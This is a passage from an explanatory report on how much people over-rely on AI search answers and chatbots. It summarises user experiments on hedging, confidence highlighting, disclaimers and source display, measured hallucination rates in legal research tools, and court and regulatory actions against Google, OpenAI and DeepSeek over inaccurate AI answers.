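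In the first four tasks, which involved popular cars, the group using the AI tool chose correctly 95 percent of the time and the group using ordinary search 92 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group was much faster, taking 1.6 minutes per task instead of 3.4, and rated the experience higher, at 4.4 out of 5 instead of 3.1.

The researchers chose the fifth task because the model tended to get it wrong. It gave the cargo space of a Toyota 4Runner with the rear seats up, although the instructions specified seats down. Among people using ordinary search, 93 percent still chose correctly, compared with 47 percent of those using the AI tool.

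Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 asked a single question in this task. The tool gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong car. The other seven got a correct answer and chose the right car. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, even though it was oddly small for such a large car. Both groups rated their results as about equally reliable, so those who got a wrong answer don't seem to have noticed.

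Whether the AI tool is worth using depends on how often it makes such mistakes and how much they matter. If one task in ten were like the fifth, the tool would save about 180 minutes over a hundred tasks and cause between four and five extra wrong choices, or roughly 40 minutes saved per mistake. Saving that much time would not justify a wrong choice for somebody buying a car, but it would for somebody settling an argument about cars.

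### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

The largest comparison, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), concerns medical decisions. Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of an illness, such as a student's sudden, very severe headache. Participants had to choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten cases.

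Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's. The experiment ran between August and October 2024, when AI summaries were still uncommon in search results, so it mostly compares chatbots with ordinary search.

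When the researchers gave the cases directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 95 percent of the time and chose the best course of action 56 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35 percent of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 45 percent. The control group chose the best course of action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

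Much of the models' knowledge didn't reach people in the conversations. People often left out important symptoms, and in 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Two people described almost the same headache to GPT-4o, which told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would probably have asked about.

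Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were relevant. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 39 percent were relevant. Users were therefore only slightly better at picking out the relevant suggestions than they would have been by choosing at random.

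Live search didn't help either. Command R+ searched the web before answering and mentioned relevant conditions more often than the other two models, but its users did no better than users of the other models. Participants couldn't tell from the interface which model they had, so this tested search itself, without the expectations that a search label might create.

After the experiment, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes. They had made no better decisions than the control group, so their good opinion of the models must have come from something else.

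Newer models would probably score higher on the cases when tested alone. Bean and colleagues doubt that this would automatically help users, because users already got far less out of the 2024 models than those models could provide. A model that prompts users for missing symptoms might do better. People who are actually ill may also describe their symptoms more fully than people acting out a written case.

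### A wrong summary above the search results

*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI summary at the top of a results page is wrong. Each of the 261 participants answered one of three medical questions: whether antioxidants help with female subfertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction helps with low back pain. Reviews of the medical evidence support only melatonin.

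All participants could search freely. One group saw ordinary search results. A second group also saw an AI summary written by a Gemini model, which the researchers had instructed to give a wrong answer whenever someone searched for the answer directly. The third group had the same summary plus a chatbot that coached people in judging sources but didn't answer the medical question.

| What people saw | Correct answers | Opened at least one result | Confidence (1–7) |
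|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 65.9% | 85.2% | 5.33 |
| Results and a wrong AI summary | 43.2% | 64.2% | 5.27 |
| Results, a wrong AI summary and a coach | 52.2% | 42.4% | 5.08 |

The wrong summary reduced correct answers by 23 points and left people about as confident as before. This result measures the harm when an AI Overview is wrong and the correct information is available just below it. AI Overviews are usually right, so it doesn't measure their effect in general.

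The ordinary results leaned toward "yes", so they weren't a neutral standard. About 40 percent of the result previews answered only "yes" and 19 percent only "no". The first clicks after each search were more lopsided, with 56 percent going to results that answered only "yes" and 2 percent to those that answered only "no". Across all three groups, 89 percent of people answered correctly about melatonin, but only 42 percent did about antioxidants and 33 percent about traction. Antioxidants and traction don't work, so the wrong summaries about them agreed with the slant of the results. Yazan and colleagues also cite research in which searching online increased people's belief in misinformation, so going back to a list of links isn't a complete remedy.

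The coach taught techniques such as looking up what other sites say about a source. Nearly everybody used the coach, for about three minutes on average and usually before searching. Fewer than half of them then opened any search result. Some participants just wanted the answer, but others liked this approach, and one wrote that it "made me think rather than just searching without thinking".

The coached group scored 14 points lower than the group with ordinary results, so Bink and colleagues are generous in saying that it matched them. The difference would have been significant by the usual standard (p = 0.043) and missed only the stricter threshold that the researchers had set because they were testing four hypotheses. The coached group's nine-point advantage over people who saw the summary alone could also be due to chance.

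AI summaries can influence opinions on disputed questions too. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four publicly debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one that emphasised either benefits or harms, at the top or in the middle of the page. Summaries emphasising benefits made attitudes more favourable by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and those emphasising harms made them less favourable by about the same amount. Only the harm summaries clearly changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported.

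Attitudes shifted further when the AI summary was at the top of the page, but the effect of position was tiny (partial eta squared of 0.004, compared with 0.052 for having a summary at all). Position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. The researchers assigned the positions at random, unlike in the browsing experiment by Agarwal and Sen. Moving AI summaries down the page might bring back some clicks, but this evidence suggests it would weaken their influence on opinion only a little.

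The study can't show whether people became more or less accurate, because an attitude on a debated topic can't be marked right or wrong like an answer about a car's cargo space. But the choice of which side to present did affect people's attitudes, since summaries on opposite sides shifted them in opposite directions.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

An AI product could tell people when its answer might be wrong, since they may not notice the mistakes themselves. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 404 Americans in *I'm Not Sure, But*. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers and their links from real Microsoft Copilot answers, and half of the answers were wrong.

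For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

When the AI hedged in the first person, the share of answers that matched the AI's fell from 81 to 75 percent, and people's accuracy rose from 64 to 73 percent. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. People who saw no AI answers were the most accurate, at 74 percent.

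The next table separates the questions the AI answered correctly from those it got wrong. The figures are estimates from an exploratory analysis and have wide margins of error.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 78% | 65% |
| AI answers, never hedged | 88% | 33% |
| First-person group: answers without a hedge | 92% | 44% |
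| First-person group: answers with a hedge | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group: answers without a hedge | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group: answers with a hedge | 83% | 48% |

Whether people do better without AI depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with the group that had no AI, people who saw unhedged answers were about 11 points more accurate when the AI was right and about 32 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, AI answers improve people's overall accuracy if more than about three quarters of them are right. The best search-integrated products do better than that on simple facts, so the experiment isn't a reason to avoid them for such questions.

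The hedges can also do harm. A first-person hedge raised accuracy by about 8.4 points on the AI's wrong answers and lowered it by about 3 points on its right ones. For an AI that is right a share *a* of the time, hedging an answer chosen at random changes accuracy by

8.4 × (1 − a) − 3.0 × a

percentage points. This is positive in the experiment, where a was 0.5, but falls to zero when a is about 0.74. At 91 percent, the accuracy Oumi measured for AI Overviews, random hedges would cost users about two correct answers in every hundred. Hedges placed only on wrong answers would always help, so their value depends on how well the model can identify its own mistakes.

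In this experiment the hedges mostly made people more careful, and people then found the mistakes themselves. Participants in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of unhedged ones. First-person hedges also worked partly as a general warning, making people more careful with answers that had no hedge. When an unhedged answer was wrong, people in the first-person group were right 44 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for people who never saw hedges.

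First-person hedges added no detectable time overall, but people became less willing to use the system. Their willingness fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, although their beliefs about how competent and honest the system was didn't change. One participant complained that it was "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges didn't reduce willingness to use the system.

### Colouring the doubtful figures

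Highlighting shows people which part of an answer to doubt. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people three more choices between SUVs, all with an AI tool. For one group, the tool marked a measurement in red if the model had assigned its digits a probability of 50 percent or lower when generating them, and in green if the probability was higher. A second group saw only the red marks, and a third saw plain text.

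The three groups, who saw plain text, red marks only, or marks in both colours, did about equally well on the two routine tasks. On the third task, where the tool tended to give wrong figures, 26 percent chose correctly with plain text, 53 percent with red marks only, and 58 percent with both colours. The marks prompted people to ask again. Among people who had put the whole comparison into their first question, 5 of 24 with coloured marks asked a useful follow-up question on the second task, and 15 of 31 did on the third. With plain text, 2 of 19 did on each task.

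This use of colour is the clearest example of a design that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. It made people much more cautious when the answer was wrong and only slightly more cautious when it was right. Li and Aral had found that similar colours lowered trust in Google's answers on average, but they didn't test whether people made better decisions.

However, the experiment's conditions favoured highlighting. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every question except the first in the third task, so its mistakes came with low confidence and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figures. In a real product, asking again may produce the same mistake. Kim and colleagues also stress that the probability of a word is not the probability that a statement is true. A model that copies an outdated price from a web page may assign the digits a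 very high probability, and the tool would then colour the wrong price green.

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, recommend that companies adopt confidence highlighting and badges for disputed claims. They cite this research as showing that such signals reduce overreliance "without sacrificing speed". But the research didn't test badges, and people took somewhat longer with the coloured marks because they asked more questions. The extra time was worthwhile, although it makes the product slower on the answers that need checking.

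### General accuracy notices

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a preregistered experiment on a similar disclaimer. In it, 508 people read a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and some were told that the quality of the chatbot's training data was uncertain. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information, and their existing attitudes mattered more.

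A more pointed warning might have an effect. Greussing and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which people found a robot newsreader less credible after researchers made them suspicious of its accuracy. But a warning only works if people notice and remember it, and they may stop noticing one that is always on the screen.

At best, a general notice could make people check everything more often. Its advantage for a company is that it barely reduces speed or popularity, and the experiment suggests this is because people mostly ignore it.

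### Putting the sources in view

People seem to use sources without opening them. In the hedging experiment, participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64 to 72 percent of answers, depending on the group, but they clicked a link for only 31 to 35 percent. One participant said they assumed the answer was right if a link's title agreed with the AI. Showing more of each source next to the answer might help people who would never click.

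He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, compared four ways of doing this. Their 372 participants used an AI research assistant with live web search to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. Every version could show the title, website and a short extract for each source, but in a different place:

- The **collapsible list** stayed hidden until the user clicked a button.
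- The **hover card** appeared when the user pointed at a citation.
- The **footer** showed all the sources below the answer.
- The **sidebar** showed each source beside the sentence that cited it.

None of the layouts changed how much people trusted the assistant, how transparent they found it or how confident they felt. The layout did affect how long they spent reading the sources they opened, which averaged 69 seconds with the collapsible list, 52 with the sidebar, 41 with the footer and 23 with the hover card. These times are short for sessions that typically lasted 23 minutes and required people to cite at least four sources. Hover cards made it easy to glance at a source and carry on writing, which may be why people who had them opened so few sources.

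A language model scored the essays for critical thinking. Essays written with the sidebar scored lower than those written with the collapsible list when the assistant's answers had few citations, and higher when they had many. Based on the published estimates, scores for the two designs were equal at roughly 18 citations per conversation. Ratings of the assistant's usefulness followed the same pattern, but were equal at about 35 citations. In an average conversation, which had about 26 citations, people with the sidebar may therefore have written slightly better essays but found the assistant slightly less useful.

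Both break-even points are rough, because the published figures are rounded and the number of citations depended on what people asked. More importantly, He and Liu didn't test whether any layout helped people reject wrong answers, and an essay can combine several sources well and still repeat a mistake they share.

### Confidence labels and quoted passages

In *When Should I Trust This?*, the largest experiment on these designs, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 participants right and wrong chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Some answers had a confidence label, a percentage or a bubble, while others had information about sources or wording that reflected how well sources agreed. A control group saw no indicator. Participants rated each answer and the chatbot before and after learning whether the answer was correct.

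The indicators had small effects on the first ratings and none once people knew whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. The experiment measured ratings rather than decisions, so it doesn't show whether the indicators would have stopped anyone from acting on a wrong answer. But if an indicator barely changes how accurate an answer seems, it is unlikely to prevent much overreliance.

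Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason for the weak effects. Some thought 85 percent confidence meant an 85 percent chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85 percent of the answer was accurate, or that 85 percent came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One person took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, adding, "So I wouldn't need to do that." She would therefore not check a wrong answer if it had a high-confidence label.

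The interviewees also saw designs in which clicking a citation or highlighted phrase opened a panel with excerpts from the source. Aral and colleagues want companies to go further and link every significant claim to a specific passage. This should make checking much faster because readers wouldn't have to search a long page. Warren and colleagues cite research on fact-checking in which people engaged more with evidence when it was built into the answer. Their own experiment didn't test the excerpt panels, so it is unknown whether quoted passages help people reject wrong answers from an ordinary chatbot.

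Excerpts would be most useful against ungrounded claims, since a reader could see at once that the passage doesn't support them. They would not help when the source itself is wrong, and they could make matters worse if the software quoted a sentence that seemed to support the answer but left out the condition that followed it.

### Why a company might not want the better design

A design that improves people's judgment can make them like a product less. First-person hedges made people more accurate but less keen to use the system. The coach frustrated people who wanted a direct answer, and one said it should "at minimum be able to answer a question as effectively as Google would". With coloured marks, satisfaction fell from 4.2 to between 3.7 and 3.9, although this could have been chance. If only one company adopts such a design, it may lose users to a competitor whose answers sound more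 certain, and those users would be no better protected than before.

A company that can't yet tell which of its answers are doubtful has a reasonable case, beyond popularity, for not hedging them all. When a product is right nine times out of ten, most of the answers it could hedge are right, and badly placed warnings waste users' time or lead them to reject good information. People's own doubts had the same drawback in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

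That case is weaker where a product has a useful signal, such as disagreement between the pages it found. The conflict between accuracy and popularity may also be smaller than these experiments suggest, because most of them lasted a single session and measured satisfaction before people had discovered any mistakes. The people who chose the wrong car, for example, were happy with the tool that had misled them. One interviewee, asked to imagine a confident answer that turned out to be wrong, said he would probably not use AI again. Nobody has yet followed users long enough to learn whether they come to prefer a product that warned them.

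## Are companies held to the accuracy that their framing promises?

If users prefer answers that sound certain, a company has little commercial reason to admit doubt. The law could provide one by penalising false claims about accuracy or by making companies liable for false answers. So far it has done this unevenly, through early rulings, settlements and voluntary commitments, and courts have differed on how far a user should believe an AI answer.

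### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Companies selling AI research tools to American lawyers made some of the boldest accuracy claims. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext said its assistant "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on "the trusted content within Westlaw", its legal database. One of its executives said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

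Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal questions to three of these retrieval-augmented products and to GPT-4 without search. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they couldn't pick the ones that the tools got wrong. The set included 80 general research questions, some from bar exams; 70 about law that had changed or that differs between courts; 30 about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion; and 22 that contained a mistaken premise.

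The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or cited nothing for its main points. A separate grader checked 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85 percent of the time.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
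| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so retrieval helped. But Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that searches only the company's own practice guides, had a low rate mainly because it often didn't give complete answers. Among complete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinated, compared with more than two fifths for the two Thomson Reuters products. By that measure, neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

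LexisNexis could still defend its slogan if "hallucination-free" means only that the linked cases exist. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case. That answer meets the narrow definition, but as the researchers point out, so would a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. LexisNexis later wrote that its promise was "not perfection" but that all linked citations were hallucination-free. Thomson Reuters executives used "hallucination" in two senses, once apparently for invented cases alone and once for any plausible falsehood. A lawyer reading the advertisements had no way of knowing which sense applied.

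Thomson Reuters replied in 2024 that its own tests had found AI-Assisted Research about 90 percent accurate on the kinds of questions its customers ask. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions weren't a typical sample. They chose hard questions because those are the ones lawyers most need to research, and because the advertisements didn't exclude them. A law firm therefore can't use the rates to estimate how often it will get a wrong answer, but they are more than enough to refute a claim that a tool avoids hallucinations. The rates are also old, since the tests ran between March and May 2024 and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards.

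Access to real sources doesn't prevent errors of this kind. Unlike the chatbots in the BBC test, Westlaw's tool often made errors even when it had relevant cases, and faulty reasoning contributed to 61 percent of its hallucinations. One answer described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. Magesh and colleagues also suspect that Westlaw's software left out links to overruled cases whose content the model still used, which would mean that readers had no links for the statements that most needed checking.

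They warn that such marketing could expose companies to claims for false advertising. US authorities have pursued similar claims about other products. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 for its summaries of hospital records. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose more about its products' accuracy. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, although it was 53 percent accurate on general writing in testing.

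Both companies had published a number, and a regulator can ask for the evidence behind it. Google's promise of a "best-in-class AI response" is much harder to disprove. This kind of enforcement may therefore lead companies to make vaguer promises, which would leave users knowing even less about how accurate a product is.

### Whose statement is an AI Overview?

A company that makes no accuracy claim may still be liable for a false answer, depending partly on whether the answer counts as the company's own statement. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled that two AI Overviews were Google's own statements (LG München I, 2026).

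Two related Munich publishers had brought the case. In January, when people typed the name of the publishers' online shop into Google and accepted its suggestion to add the German word for "scam", they got an AI Overview that began with "Yes". It described the shop as known for dubious business practices, listed the supposed tricks, such as luring customers into subscriptions, and advised victims on what to do. The source listed first was a law firm's warning about another company and didn't mention the publishers.

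The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google answered that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred the publishers to an online form, which they filled in. A similar Overview was still appearing on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the Overview had changed and warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

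Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information, as a search engine does. Germany's highest civil court has held that search engines needn't vet the pages they list and must act only when someone points out an obvious violation of the law. It reasoned that nobody could check the whole web and that people can't make use of the internet without search engines.

The Munich court held that neither reason applies to AI Overviews. People can find pages from the list of links, so the Overview is only a convenience. Google can check an Overview by comparing it with the pages used to write it, without having to investigate other people's websites. The model had also arranged the material under its own headings and generated its own wording for the answer. Most importantly, the Overview contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, such as that the publishers were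 connected to the dubious company.

Protecting Google would also have left the publishers with nobody to sue. They couldn't demand a retraction from the law firm, which had written nothing false about them.

The court's argument is strongest for answers that their sources don't support. It is harder to apply when an Overview accurately repeats a false page, as Google's apparently did with the satirical post about the boxing match. But the court also held Google responsible for complaints that may have come from customer reviews, because the Overview had reworded them into new statements. By this reasoning, citing sources that support an answer would give Google only limited protection, since summarising nearly always involves rewording.

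The court's belief that Google can check its Overviews is reasonable. Xu and colleagues checked Overviews reliably with software in their audit, though only after the Overviews had appeared and without having to produce an answer in a second or two. Because the publishers had complained, the court left open whether Google must check every Overview in advance or only those that people complain about.

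The ruling is only a preliminary injunction, which required less proof from the publishers than a full trial would, and it awards no damages. It bars Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court rejected the request on two points, one of them because the publishers hadn't shown that the statement was false. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal. In a statement reproduced by Security Management, the company said that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews are accurate. Oumi's test suggests that this is probably true for simple facts, but it doesn't answer the complaint of a publisher that an inaccurate overview described as a fraud.

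### Does a warning defeat the reader's belief?

An American court had already reached the opposite result in a case about ChatGPT. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued over an answer that a journalist, Frederick Riehl, received in May 2023. Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and given it a link. ChatGPT, then a chat-only product, first responded that it couldn't open links. When Riehl tried again, it produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The real lawsuit did not involve Walters.

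A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. One of her reasons was that a reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the answer as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the link, OpenAI's terms and notices warned of errors, and he had seen it make things up before. He found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was untrue, and he never published it. She also found that OpenAI hadn't been at fault and that Walters had suffered no loss he could recover.

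The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Georgia judge considered one well-informed reader who had received a specific warning, while the Munich court considered ordinary people glancing at a search page. The German injunction also didn't require Google to be at fault, whereas Walters had to prove fault to win damages. *Walters* therefore only weakly supports the idea that a general notice is enough. If Riehl had believed the answer and printed it, at least two of the facts that helped OpenAI would have been missing.

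Later American cases may test this. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false AI statements, without deciding who is right. A 2025 suit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is closer to the Munich case. The company says an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it.

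Google has done better against publishers who object to lost traffic. Rao (2026) reports in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* that a federal judge ruled for Google against the education company Chegg and Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone*. They had brought competition claims about the use of publishers' content and the loss of visitors, so the ruling doesn't bear on whether Google is liable when an Overview is false.

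### What Italy required of DeepSeek

Regulators can also act against inadequate warnings without waiting for a false answer to harm someone. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM (2025), which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek in April 2025. It alleged that DeepSeek hadn't told users clearly enough that its chatbot could hallucinate. AGCOM's *Delibera 273/25/CONS* (2025) records that the only notice in the chat window was a line in English, "AI-generated, for reference only".

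DeepSeek replied that this line, and a similar one in answers on sensitive subjects, already informed users well enough. It also argued that no company has found a way to eliminate hallucinations. It still offered changes, and in December 2025 the AGCM made them binding and closed the case without finding an infringement.

DeepSeek must now keep a notice under the text box, in Italian for anyone who writes in Italian. Translated, it reads, "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies." A similar notice appears above the button for creating an account, and another inside answers about medicine, law or money. DeepSeek also promised to translate its terms of use and to reduce hallucinations through better training data and access to current sources. If it breaks these commitments, it faces a fine of up to €10 million.

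The AGCM opened a parallel case against the French company Mistral in June 2025. Reuters reported in April 2026 that the authority had closed its investigations of DeepSeek, Mistral and a Turkish company after all three agreed to add permanent disclaimers.

The new wording is clearly better than "for reference only", which readers could mistake for a remark about copyright. The authority called the new wording effective because of its language, prominence, link to the terms and use of the word "always". But the authority cited no test of whether people notice or act on such a line, and the experiment on nanoparticles in sunscreen found that a disclaimer made no significant difference to trust. DeepSeek's new notice closely resembles the one ChatGPT was already showing, so the case brought DeepSeek up to the industry's usual standard but did not raise that standard.

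The promise to reduce hallucinations would matter more to users, since fewer wrong answers help even people who never read a notice. It is also the hardest part to enforce, because the decision sets no target rate and no test. DeepSeek could make a small improvement and truthfully say it had complied.

### Who should do the checking?

Google told the Munich court that sensible users can see from the links that an Overview rests on other people's pages, and know not to trust AI blindly. This argument has some merit. As DeepSeek pointed out, nobody can build a model that never errs. Only the user can know what an answer will be used for, and so decide to check a drug dose but not a football score. If companies had to pay for every mistake, they might also withdraw products that are right nine times out of ten, or make them refuse far more questions.

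The Munich judges accepted that users can check an AI Overview, and may even know they should, but held that this doesn't excuse a false statement. In the same way, German courts already hold that a newspaper can be liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. An AI Overview also makes sense on its own, and the two in this case gave no sign that they might be unreliable. The judges added that an Overview would lose most of its usefulness if readers had to check every link.

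A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence in 2024 in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Magesh and colleagues cite as an early case of liability for a chatbot's output. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, but it also linked to an airline page that gave the correct rule. Air Canada argued that he could have read that page. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was more accurate than another, and ordered the airline to compensate him.

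The behavioural evidence mostly supports the Munich court's view of how people read, since they rarely open the sources cited in an Overview. But the court went too far in supposing that readers have no reason to check. Many Americans distrust AI summaries, so they seem to have absorbed the general warning that Google relies on. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues suggests that they lack a way to tell which answers to doubt.

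This weakens the companies' argument more than low click rates do. It is fair to hold people responsible for a risk they can recognise and avoid, but a notice that is identical on every answer doesn't help them tell which answers are risky. Checking also takes far more time when users do it. If 10,000 people read an Overview and each spends one minute checking it, they use about 167 hours in total, while Google could have compared the text with its sources once. Google would save less time for users on rare searches, which only one or two people may ever make, and comparing the text with its sources can't help where the sources are wrong.

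A sensible division would give companies the checks that only they can make easily, such as whether the cited pages support an accusation against a named business, and leave users to decide how much to rely on an answer. The Munich court suggested a more modest version, in which a duty to check might begin with a complaint. That would protect the publishers, who knew about the false answer and could report it, but it would do little for someone who believes a wrong answer about a medicine and so has no reason to complain.

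### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

The European Union has regulated these products by category. Its Digital Services Act places extra duties on search engines and online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can respond to users' questions, "including by searching the web".

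Two Italian regulators had already disagreed over the same question in the DeepSeek case. The communications regulator, AGCOM, considered DeepSeek to function as a search engine because people use it instead of a traditional one to access knowledge. The competition authority rejected that view. It typed "Hi, how are you?" in Italian into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a Dalida song with a similar title, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. DeepSeek searched the web only when a user pressed the search button, and even then it relied on its training for some requests, such as explaining Pythagoras' theorem.

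The competition authority also objected that the Act covers "intermediary services", which carry, temporarily store or host other people's information, and that it wasn't clear a chatbot does any of these. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't assign search engines to any of the three types of service either, so the gap existed before ChatGPT. The Commission's announcement doesn't address this.

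Calling ChatGPT a hybrid describes it better than either Italian position does, but it leaves the boundary between search and chat unclear. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties will apply to the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. The Commission doesn't appear to have separated this function from ordinary chat, and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as a related system whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Otherwise, the rules could cover a question about today's exchange rate but not one about Claude Shannon's birthday, answered without a search in the same window.

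From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including risks to elections, public security and users' physical and mental well-being, and submit to independent audits. These duties concern the design of the service as a whole and don't make OpenAI liable for a particular wrong answer or set a minimum accuracy. Being labelled a search engine also doesn't give a company the legal protection that Google sought in Munich, where the court considered who had composed the statement rather than what kind of service had displayed it. A company could therefore have a search engine's duties but no immunity for the answers its model writes.

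The designation may improve accuracy most by letting outsiders measure it. Approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to examine whether AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Data from similar requests could show how often people open the sources behind wrong answers.
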